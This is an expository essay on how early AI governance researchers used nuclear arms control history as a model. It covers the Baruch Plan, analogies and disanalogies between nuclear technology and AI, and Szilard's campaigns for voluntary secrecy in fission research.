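# Nuclear Arms Control History as a Model in Early AI Governance Research

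## The nuclear history and the researchers who turned to it

Nuclear arms control is the treaties, inspections and understandings governments have used to try to limit nuclear weapons since 1945. AI governance is a younger field that studies the rules and institutions that might keep artificial intelligence safe and put it to good use. Between about 2013 and 2022, a small number of AI governance researchers turned to the history of nuclear arms control because they thought AI might become as important as nuclear technology. They wanted to know who had foreseen the danger of nuclear weapons, whether scientists could keep the dangerous parts of the technology secret, and why the most ambitious plan for control, in 1946, failed.

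The comparison has since moved into politics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a magazine that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It also noted that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had suggested an AI counterpart to the US regulator of nuclear power plants. The magazine's contributors thought the differences between the two technologies mattered more than the similarities.

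### Fission and the two kinds of bomb

A neutron that strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom can split it, a process called fission that releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction. This growth is essential because a single fission releases very little energy. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that it must be scaled up by more than 20 orders of magnitude. If the number of fissions doubles at each step, eighty steps turn one fission into about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium-235.

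Very few materials can sustain a chain reaction fast enough to explode. One is uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, a slightly heavier form of the element that can't be used this way. The two are chemically identical, so bomb-makers have to separate them by their small difference in mass. According to Ord, this separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Another usable material is plutonium-239, which is made in a nuclear reactor. The reactor sustains a controlled chain reaction, in which some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, it can then be extracted chemically.

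Fissile materials can sustain the explosive chain reaction of a nuclear weapon, and the main ones are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Uranium-235 is hard to obtain but fairly easy to detonate. The designers fired one piece of it at another down a gun barrel. Plutonium was cheaper to produce, but it starts reacting too early and fizzles unless explosives crush it inward from all sides. Ord thinks the Americans would probably not have mastered that technique in time without three particular experts. The Americans worked on both types of bomb in parallel and finished the first bombs of the two types within three days of each other.

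### Chronology

- December 1938. The German chemist Otto Hahn, working with Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons split uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch completed the basic theory within weeks. By the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, was by then urging colleagues to withhold their results.
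- August 1939 to September 1942. A letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who got a Uranium Committee out of it and not much else. American spending over these three years came to about $15 million.
- September 1942 to August 1945. The Manhattan Project, with Britain as junior partner, built the bomb. Ord counts it from the appointment of General Leslie Groves as its head; other accounts begin it in 1941. The whole American effort since 1939 cost about $1.8 billion, or $30 billion in 2016 money, nearly all of it in these last three years. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed some 125,000 people.
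- July and August 1945. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July, dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.
- 1946. The new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study international control, the name people then used for placing atomic energy under binding multilateral rules or an international body. In March a State Department group produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which proposed international ownership of dangerous atomic activities. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version, the Baruch Plan, on 14 June. The Soviet Union replied on 19 June with a plan to ban the weapons first. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.
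- 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended a four-year American monopoly. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study by the research service of the US Congress, gives the date as 23 September, which is when President Truman announced the test. The UN talks stopped that November.
- 1952 to 1964. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. The United States tested the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed.
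- July 1957. The IAEA came into being, with the double task of promoting peaceful nuclear technology and checking that states did not divert it to weapons.
- July 1968 to March 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature and then entered into force. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate towards disarmament.
- May 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements in Moscow that limited their long-range missiles and their defences against missiles.

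Wu's study appeared three months after the Moscow agreements, and Clement Zablocki, the congressman who introduced it, wrote that the end of the arms race might be in sight. The world's stock of warheads did not start falling until the late 1980s. According to Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, it is now rising again for the first time since the end of the Cold War. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observed that several nuclear arms control treaties had collapsed just as people were looking to them as an inspiration for AI. A researcher writing in 2018 or 2019 could present the decades after 1957 as a slow, partial success. That reading is harder to sustain now, though the recent setbacks mainly concern the size of existing arsenals, which is a separate question from the spread of weapons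 to new states.

### The researchers and their questions

Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had used the comparison before any of the main studies appeared. Shulman (2011) imagined a state launching an "AI Manhattan Project" so that it alone would have the most advanced systems for a few months to a few years. He reasoned that such systems would speed up invention, so a rival only months behind might be many generations behind in weapons, and the leader might then be able to disarm that rival safely.

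Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, took up the same worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how to achieve what its abstract calls "a controlled detonation" of machine intelligence. He used nuclear history as evidence on two narrower points: how long a leader keeps its lead, and what it does with an overwhelming one. On the first, he compared six strategically important technologies of the twentieth century and found that the second superpower trailed the first by between one and 60 months, with a gap of 49 months for the atomic bomb. On the second, the United States of 1945 to 1949 came closest to a test case. This discussion takes up only a few pages of the book.

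Leó Szilárd had become a stock example of someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully acted to reduce the risk. MIRI wanted to know whether the story was true and whether it held any lesson for advanced AI. Katja Grace's 72-page report, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (October 2015), draws on primary and secondary sources and on interviews, including one with a historian of nuclear secrecy, recorded in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. She found the story partly true. MIRI's announcement of her findings, *New report* (2015), credits Szilárd with several good predictions and some success in keeping results out of print, but says his efforts may have made little difference. It also notes that nobody had separately vetted the conclusions. The research project AI Impacts later listed the case among early attempts to prevent a predicted danger,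 and asked how well each one fitted the AI situation, whether it worked and, if not, how it failed.

Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Copenhagen, was interested mainly in what happened after the bomb was built. *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (Maas, 2018) tests two assumptions he found in debates about military AI: that arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore calls for governance that cut against their perceived interests. He thought nuclear history counted against both, since weapons had spread more slowly than people feared and small groups of experts had helped bring about arms control.

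*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) added a third lesson, drawn from the study of nuclear accidents. After the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to fail now and then in ways their operators cannot foresee. These systems have many hidden interactions and no slack between the parts, so a fault in one part spreads straight to the next. He called such failures "normal accidents". For example, small faults in the American nuclear forces' network of warning satellites, airborne bombers and command posts grew into major false alarms. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018), which had developed the lesson in more detail, argued that machine-learning systems fit Perrow's description even better than reactors do. Nobody can fully inspect their workings,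 they act faster than a supervisor can react, and added safety devices are themselves parts that can break. A human supervisor may therefore offer less protection than intended, particularly in combat. Maas allowed exceptions where decisions are slow enough for someone to catch a mistake. This lesson is one of the least vulnerable to the objection that AI is not a bomb, because it concerns how people operate complicated machinery and doesn't depend on AI resembling nuclear technology.

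The most detailed study of the 1946 plans came from Waqar Zaidi, a historian who had earlier written about proposals to put aviation under international control, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was then part of Bostrom's institute. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) started from the hope that powerful people might put aside narrow interests and cooperate when faced with a technology that could destroy everyone. To see whether people actually would, they followed American and, as far as the sources allowed, Soviet policy through the 1940s. They acknowledged that they relied on the work of other historians, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and that the Soviet record is thin.

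Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher at the same institute, studied the earlier period, from the discovery of fission to the bombing of Japan. He wanted a reference case for how a "transformative" technology gets built, including which steps were hard, what they cost, and when secrecy worked. He broke the bomb down into its prerequisites and graded each by difficulty, partly by looking at how many countries had failed at it. Ord describes the wartime race as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers attempted the bomb. But the attempts were far from independent. By his account, the British had to tell the Americans that a slow-neutron bomb would not work, and the Soviets learned of plutonium's value from spies.

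The researchers were not independent of one another. Zaidi and Dafoe thank Bostrom and Shulman for their help and credit Ord with having covered the earlier period; Ord thanks Grace and relies on her work for Szilard; Maas was an affiliate of Dafoe's centre. When several of them draw the same lesson, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be among strangers. Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe all stop by about 1951, before the IAEA or the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, which leaves Maas as the main early writer on the institutions that survived. Outside this group, Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) examined a wider range of weapons that states have tried to ban or regulate, and concluded that a ban on all military AI was probably infeasible but that narrower agreements might work.

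### Why they chose the nuclear case

States have tried to regulate many other technologies, from aircraft to biological weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe gave the fullest reasons for preferring nuclear technology as a model. People saw it as momentous as soon as they learned of it, so politicians, scientists and the public argued about how to govern it before the rules were settled. Many of those in power thought it might end civilisation. It also rested on complex, fast-moving science, and rival states were racing to develop it. Their second choice of model would have been aviation.

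The claim that everyone recognised the bomb's importance at once is true of 1945 but much less so of 1939. Wu also describes immediate recognition, and points out that the technology was first demonstrated in war. Before Hiroshima, physicists in several countries had grasped the possibility of a bomb within months of the discovery of fission, but the American government did little for three years. When the British sent a report on their more advanced work, the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and it took a visiting physicist, Mark Oliphant, to get the American effort moving. This history gives AI researchers no example of a government acting promptly on expert warnings alone.

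The other attraction was the American monopoly. For four years only one government had the bomb, and influential people inside it seriously discussed handing it over. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a rare moment. In December 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes, previously a hawk on the subject, adopted a modified form of a plan whose final stage had the United States converting its bombs to peaceful use. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report was, by every indication, written in the belief that its scheme could work. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as was the Soviet Union.

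## What it means to use nuclear history as a model

Researchers used nuclear history as a template to copy, as proof that something is possible, as a source of causal mechanisms, or as a warning. Some of these uses need far more evidence than others, and a single study often combines more than one.

### Four uses of a historical case

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are using nuclear history as a template. Few early researchers did this. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case. She found that the earliest tended to study the uncertain 1940s, while later ones often turned to the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control treaties, which one could imagine rebuilding. One of her later examples is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), modeled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate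 advanced AI at home, share its benefits and withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside. Copying an institution requires the two technologies to match closely, because an inspection agency designed to weigh uranium can do little about software.

One case is enough to prove that something is possible. Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is that governments may seriously discuss schemes that would normally look naive, and even adopt them as policy. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report envisaged obligations on states more binding and intrusive than those in the UN Charter, and nobody made comparable proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe name two conditions that helped, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. The episode proves that a government can adopt such a scheme as its negotiating position, but not that a rival would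 sign.

A mechanism is a causal process that might operate again wherever the same causes are present, even if the technologies are very different. Ord gives a good example when he discusses why it mattered to know that a bomb could be built. A government considering a bomb programme had to decide how much to spend without knowing how much was enough. If it spent too little, it lost the money and got no weapon. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner collects. Once a government knew the bomb was feasible, it also knew that spending enough would produce one. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme in 1942, and again immediately after Hiroshima. This reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to nuclear weapons, so it should apply to any research programme that is very expensive and might fail.

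Researchers also drew warnings from nuclear history. Ord cautioned against leaving safety work until just before a powerful AI system is finished, because rivals are likely to be close behind and the leader will have little time to spare. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that violent solutions can become respectable. During the American nuclear monopoly, several generals and some well-known newspaper columnists argued for using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. In 2011, Shulman worried that the leader in AI might be able to disarm its rivals, which would create a similar temptation.

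Hatz argues that warnings don't need the two technologies to be alike, and that their differences make warnings informative. This is true of a warning such as "inspection worked for uranium and will not work for software". But the warning people usually take from the Baruch Plan, that a scheme will fail again if it seems to lock in one country's lead, holds only if the causes of the 1946 failure are present in AI too.

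### The argument in premises

Most of the comparisons have the same structure, whether or not the researchers spell it out:

1. Nuclear technology had feature F.
2. F helped (or hindered) control.
3. AI has F (or lacks it).
4. So, other things being equal, control of AI will be easier (or harder).

For example, one could argue that nuclear weapons were easier to control because a bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to get, and that AI will be harder to control because software needs no such material. Each step of this argument could be wrong.

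Premise 1 fails when the history is mistaken. In 1945 and 1946 many Americans wrongly believed in an "atomic secret", a piece of knowledge that would let the Soviet Union build a bomb if it leaked. Atomic scientists kept pointing out that the basic science was already public and that building a bomb depended on expertise, industry and money. The American government published a semi-technical account of the project, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Someone who believed in the secret might conclude that governments could control nuclear technology by guarding it, and that AI is different because researchers publish so much.

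The second premise is the hardest to establish, because a feature can be present without having the effect people credit it with. Hiroshima's net effect on control, for example, could have been positive or negative. Many writers say that it helped by showing everyone the danger, and that AI has had no equivalent. It did get radical proposals a hearing in Washington, but it also proved to the Soviet leadership that the bomb worked, and they sped up their own programme at once.

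Premise 3 can go out of date. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe described relations among the great powers as much less zero-sum than in the 1940s. In 2022, Ord hoped that AI would escape the wartime arms-race dynamic, partly because the new technologies were not weapons. By 2025, Hatz was describing "intense competition for global leadership in AI", and noted that the best comparison might shift faster than researchers can publish.

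Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. AI may lack F but have something else that serves the same purpose. Baker (2023), one of the works Hatz reviewed, studied how states verified nuclear treaties and thought verification might be manageable for AI if inspectors focused on chips. The argument also holds only "other things being equal", and the two technologies differ in many ways.

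### Zaidi and Dafoe's list

Zaidi and Dafoe were unusually open about these problems. The five similarities they list are the reasons already given for choosing the nuclear case: early recognition of the technology's power, a rich and partly ethical debate fed by uncertainty, fear for human survival, rivalry between states, and fast-moving science. The first three concern how people reacted. They make the 1940s a good period for studying debate about a dangerous technology, but they don't show that governments could control AI by similar means. They also hold only if people come to see AI the same way, which is less certain.

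Their disanalogies, meaning differences that weaken an inference from one case to the other, come in two groups. Seven concern the technology:

| Difference | Nuclear technology | AI, as they saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Private development | States funded and controlled it in its first decades | Mostly companies, which will probably carry on whatever governments do |
| Openness | Closely guarded, though the basic science was widely known | International, widely held and public |
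| Diffusion | A few sites and unclear economic value in 1943–1951 | Already in use worldwide, with lower barriers to entry and greater economic promise |
| Visibility of risk | Easy to see how a bomb is dangerous | Accident risks are subtle, rest on theory or sound fantastic |
| Difficulty of safety | Accidents are easier to manage, since bombs and reactors do not adapt | Complex systems that adapt |
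| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and supply controls disrupt little industry | Harder on both counts |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious levelling-off |

Another four concern the historical setting. Nuclear weapons arrived at the end of a catastrophic war, and the world had seen them destroy two cities. The negotiating powers had just been allies, although their political and economic systems were incompatible. They also knew less about each other and had less in common culturally than the great powers did in 2021.

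Not all of these items make AI harder to control than nuclear technology. Mutual ignorance was an obstacle in 1946, so better information should make agreement easier now. Openness makes a technology harder to contain, but it could also help, since Zaidi and Dafoe found that secrecy damaged policymaking in the 1940s and could undermine support for cooperation.

Two of the differences in the table also apply to a later period than the one Zaidi and Dafoe studied. Neither side had intercontinental missiles in 1946, and neither could be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, so there was no plateau in strategic value for the negotiators to rely on. Verification was also poor. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Washington knew little about the Soviet programme, and many policymakers were so confident of their lead that they opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. On these two points,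 the negotiators of 1946 were in a position more like that of people thinking about AI than the table suggests. The contrast with AI is much stronger for the treaties of the 1970s.

### One observation

Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is, to some extent, a single observation. One large shock could have changed the result. They cite a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. The failure of the talks is therefore very weak evidence of how often such talks would fail.

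They propose giving less weight to the outcome and examining steps within the episode, such as how officials took in information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, sounded conciliatory when he reached New York in October 1946, and American officials expected him to go fairly easy on the Baruch Plan. He then attacked it before the UN General Assembly and called Baruch "conceited". Such misreadings happened repeatedly, so they are better evidence of a mechanism than one failed vote.

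This remedy is limited. The same small group of people produced most of these moments during the same quarrel, so fifty of them are worth much less than one moment from each of fifty negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They may well be right, but this is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances, and it depends on their reading of the causes because there was no second attempt to compare.

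Ord had a little more to work with because he could compare wartime bomb programmes. For example, British and German physicists both wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. The Americans eventually corrected the British, but the Germans never found the mistake and had to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. The comparison shows that a simple measurement error was a serious obstacle, which someone who studied only the successful American programme could easily miss.

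Both studies make modest claims. Zaidi and Dafoe say that none of the historical episodes offers "a clean analogy", and that they are better used as inspiration and as a way to learn about mechanisms. Ord asks readers to treat the making of the bomb as a detailed account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. He expects it to offer hints about dangers and strategies that people might otherwise overlook. Both approaches assume that nuclear history resembles AI development closely enough to be informative, which critics dispute.

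### Other precedents

Zaidi and Dafoe's second choice of model is international control of aviation, which people proposed between the wars because they feared bombing. Aviation is a better model than the nuclear case on several items in the table, since private firms built aircraft, the industry had spread to many countries, and its commercial value was clear. But unlike the nuclear case, it has no single state that held a monopoly and seriously considered giving it up.

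Chemical weapons are a more hopeful precedent, since most states agreed to ban them in a 1993 convention that includes inspections. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a way to judge how far that success might transfer, by separating the desirability of a restriction from its feasibility. Desirability depends on how a country weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilising politics. The think tank CNAS, in its summary of the article, gives the different treatment of chemical and nuclear weapons as the best illustration. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive, yet nuclear states have kept them, presumably because they value them more. If AI turns out to be as useful to armies as its enthusiasts expect, the chemical ban is a poor guide to whether states will restrict it.

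Biological weapons pose a verification problem similar to AI's, because laboratories use much the same equipment for medicine as for weapons. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it. Someone worried mainly about cheating would learn more from this case than from the missile treaties of the same year.

Researchers had also looked beyond weapons before 2023. Allen and Chan, in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), compared nuclear technology with aerospace, cyber and biotechnology to draw lessons for American policy. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to ask whether AI needs one central body. They observed that in 1947 nineteen countries took eight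 months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. The later round covered much more than tariffs, so the number of members was not the only cause of the delay. Still, comparing several cases can show how results vary with circumstances, which studying the Baruch Plan alone can't do.

Researchers still draw on the nuclear case. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, gives three reasons for relying on it: the risks are of comparable scale, it provides the longest record of hostile superpowers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. The record of agreements is a good reason, though it comes mostly from the later treaties, not the 1940s. The shared intuitions make the argument easier to follow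 but are not evidence that the comparison is sound.

### The charge of false equivalence

After politicians and AI executives took up the comparison, critics attacked it directly. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, wrote that treating AI as an existential threat like nuclear weapons was distorting the conversation about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues more specifically that, because AI is a general-purpose technology, a policy modelled on nuclear control would raise false hopes of stopping the spread of models and draw attention away from AI's economic uses. Even the European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, which urges nuclear experts to get involved in AI, acknowledges compelling arguments against nuclear models of governance.

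McNamara, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, raised the charge of "false equivalence" as a question in his subtitle. He agreed that a misleading comparison could produce futile policies, but he thought the debate had been too narrow. He wanted to add, among other ideas, a Cold War proposal called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and persists until others respond in kind. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology hardly applies to this idea, which concerns how rivals behave rather than what they are building. His suggestion that the European Union might go first is less convincing. By his own account, the EU lags behind the United States and China in AI, so those countries would have little reason to match its restraint.

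Hatz gives the most developed reply. She argues that the critics assume the analogy is useful only as a template, when researchers also use it to find precise terms for strategic problems, to learn what won't work and to make bold proposals discussable. This is a fair description of the early studies. But her review covers only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so she was likely to find the comparison useful. The review also can't show whether the comparison has misled the public debate, which was Afina and Lewis's complaint. Hatz adds that scholars should keep examining the analogy because policymakers already use it, which is a good reason to get the history right whether or not the comparison helps.

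## Voluntary secrecy in fission research and in AI

Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing on the chain reaction before any government had thought of asking them to. His campaign is the closest parallel in nuclear history to the position of an AI researcher who must decide whether to publish a worrying result.

Voluntary secrecy is an agreement among scientists to withhold results, with no law compelling them. Under journal restraint, editors delay a paper or send it to people who can judge its dangers. A secret patent establishes an inventor's claim to an idea, but the government does not print the patent. State classification makes disclosure a crime. Alex Wellerstein, the historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace that American practice moved gradually between 1939 and 1943 from self-censorship by individuals to censorship by the physics journals, then to control by civilian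 officials, and finally to control by the army.

### The secret patent

Szilard worked out the principle of the chain reaction in London in 1933. He didn't know which element would sustain one, and nobody discovered fission for another five years. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936, because the government would keep the patent secret only if it owned it.

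Patents normally make inventions public, so Szilard's patent was a strange way to keep his invention secret. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted attention. A patent filed as a military secret had to go before security and technical officials, who might then pay for experiments, but they didn't. MIRI, summarising Grace's report, leaves Szilard's motive open and says the patent achieved neither secrecy nor military interest.

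By 1935 Szilard was proposing a wider scheme, in which nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart quotes his letter in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which reconstructs the campaign from the participants' papers and from interviews. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought secrecy was alien to science, suspected that Szilard wanted money from his patents, and considered the chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and says there was no good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work.

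According to Physics World, Szilard was later glad that he had not started his search in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb first. The research that would have confirmed his warning could also have helped Germany.

### The appeals of 1939

The discovery of fission made a nuclear chain reaction seem much more plausible and made the idea much easier to think of. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it independently within about a week. Szilard, by then unemployed in New York, asked Fermi to keep the subject quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play it down, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen and prepare for it.

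On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists in New York might ask for a halt to publication, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris and mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, and they estimated about two per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi thought publication was a matter of scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. Almost at once they learned that Joliot-Curie's group had published the same finding in *Nature*. Ord dates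 the French paper to 18 March and Weart to 16 March.

Fermi thought there was now no secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determined whether a chain reaction could run. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

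The scheme gathered support quickly. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it in Britain. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but drafted a letter asking his Copenhagen institute to take part. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its results. The organisers also brought in John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper.

Joliot-Curie refused on about 5 April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. As far as he could tell, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department, and he doubted that every laboratory would honour it. His team also hoped to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they might lose the funding for it if they published second. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union in any case.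 A press report in February had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the discovery, so the secret seemed to be out. Szilard corrected the error by cable, but Joliot-Curie did not change his answer. Weart suspects that the French would have found the plan more believable if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

The second French paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart thinks it may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

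Weart writes that the campaign came "within an inch of success", which seems too generous. Most of the people the plan needed had agreed to it, but the March paper was already in print, and several people had thought of a chain reaction independently. French agreement would probably have kept one number uncertain for some months longer. Those months might have mattered, since war was less than half a year away.

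### The withholding of 1940

Once war began, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's Uranium Committee for help in restricting publication. He suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, whose reputations depended on publishing. In April 1940 an admiral observing the committee told the scientists that they could censor themselves if they wished.

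Szilard began with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February to hold a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. When Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, took Szilard's side.

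In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on making the element later called plutonium from ordinary uranium. Turner hadn't realized that this was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, falsely implying that an official secrecy scheme existed, and Turner delayed publication.

Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June printed Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's discovery of neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. The two had missed the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, took the opportunity to propose that journal editors send fission papers to a committee he chaired. The committee would pass harmless papers for printing, circulate sensitive ones to a limited group, and eventually publish those with their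 original dates. Editors agreed, and within weeks Breit controlled all American publication on fission. The government took no part. After Glenn Seaborg's team discovered plutonium, it submitted its findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, as a review in *Inference* recounts.

Several things helped Breit succeed where Szilard had failed. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, who said he would have opposed Breit's scheme six months earlier, now felt that the United States was practically at war. Breit had an official position, and his scheme protected authors' claims to priority. It also needed no agreement from outside the United States. Szilard had tried to build an international pact among competitors, which is much harder than getting one country's editors to cooperate.

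### The graphite result and Germany

Weart thought that withholding the carbon measurement from publication might have changed the course of the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was far easier to obtain than heavy water. The usual account is that Germany relied on heavy water because the physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in January 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Ord thinks Szilard's intervention probably caused this reliance, though he notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in 1940, which the Germans don't appear to have noticed.

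Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the results in the German reports with modern data. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and the value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite, and the corrected value is 7.7. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe's measurement was about a fifth too high, but even at the corrected value his graphite was barely usable. It contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi tried.

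The American figure was not much better. Anderson and Fermi got 3.0 in April 1940 from commercial graphite, which should have absorbed more because of its impurities. Park and colleagues think faults in the experiment made the result too low by chance, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 for pure carbon in his early reports to the German army, so publication would have given the Germans experimental support for a number they already had.

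The Germans also lacked clean raw material. The purest graphite is made from petroleum coke, and American supplies of it to Germany stopped in January 1940. The Americans seriously considered giving up on graphite until, in the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a company that had found exceptionally pure coke at a nearby Pennsylvania oil refiner. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle had detected the boron in the graphite by April 1941. The army's review of February 1942 took his finding into account and judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

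The claim that secrecy misled Germany therefore looks weak. Publishing Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to keep looking for purer carbon in 1940, and Hanle eventually found a sugar with almost no boron in it. But coke was so scarce that German steelmakers couldn't get enough. The new evidence also undermines Ord's use of graphite as an example of one wrong measurement delaying a whole programme.

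### The silence in the journals

Secrecy can also give information away. Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because prominent physicists' names were disappearing from the journals. The best-documented example is that of Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck, and who wrote to Stalin in April 1942. According to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, he had noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing on fission. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes a second-hand recollection by the Soviet scientist Igor Golovin that American silence about Flerov's discovery helped convince the Soviets.

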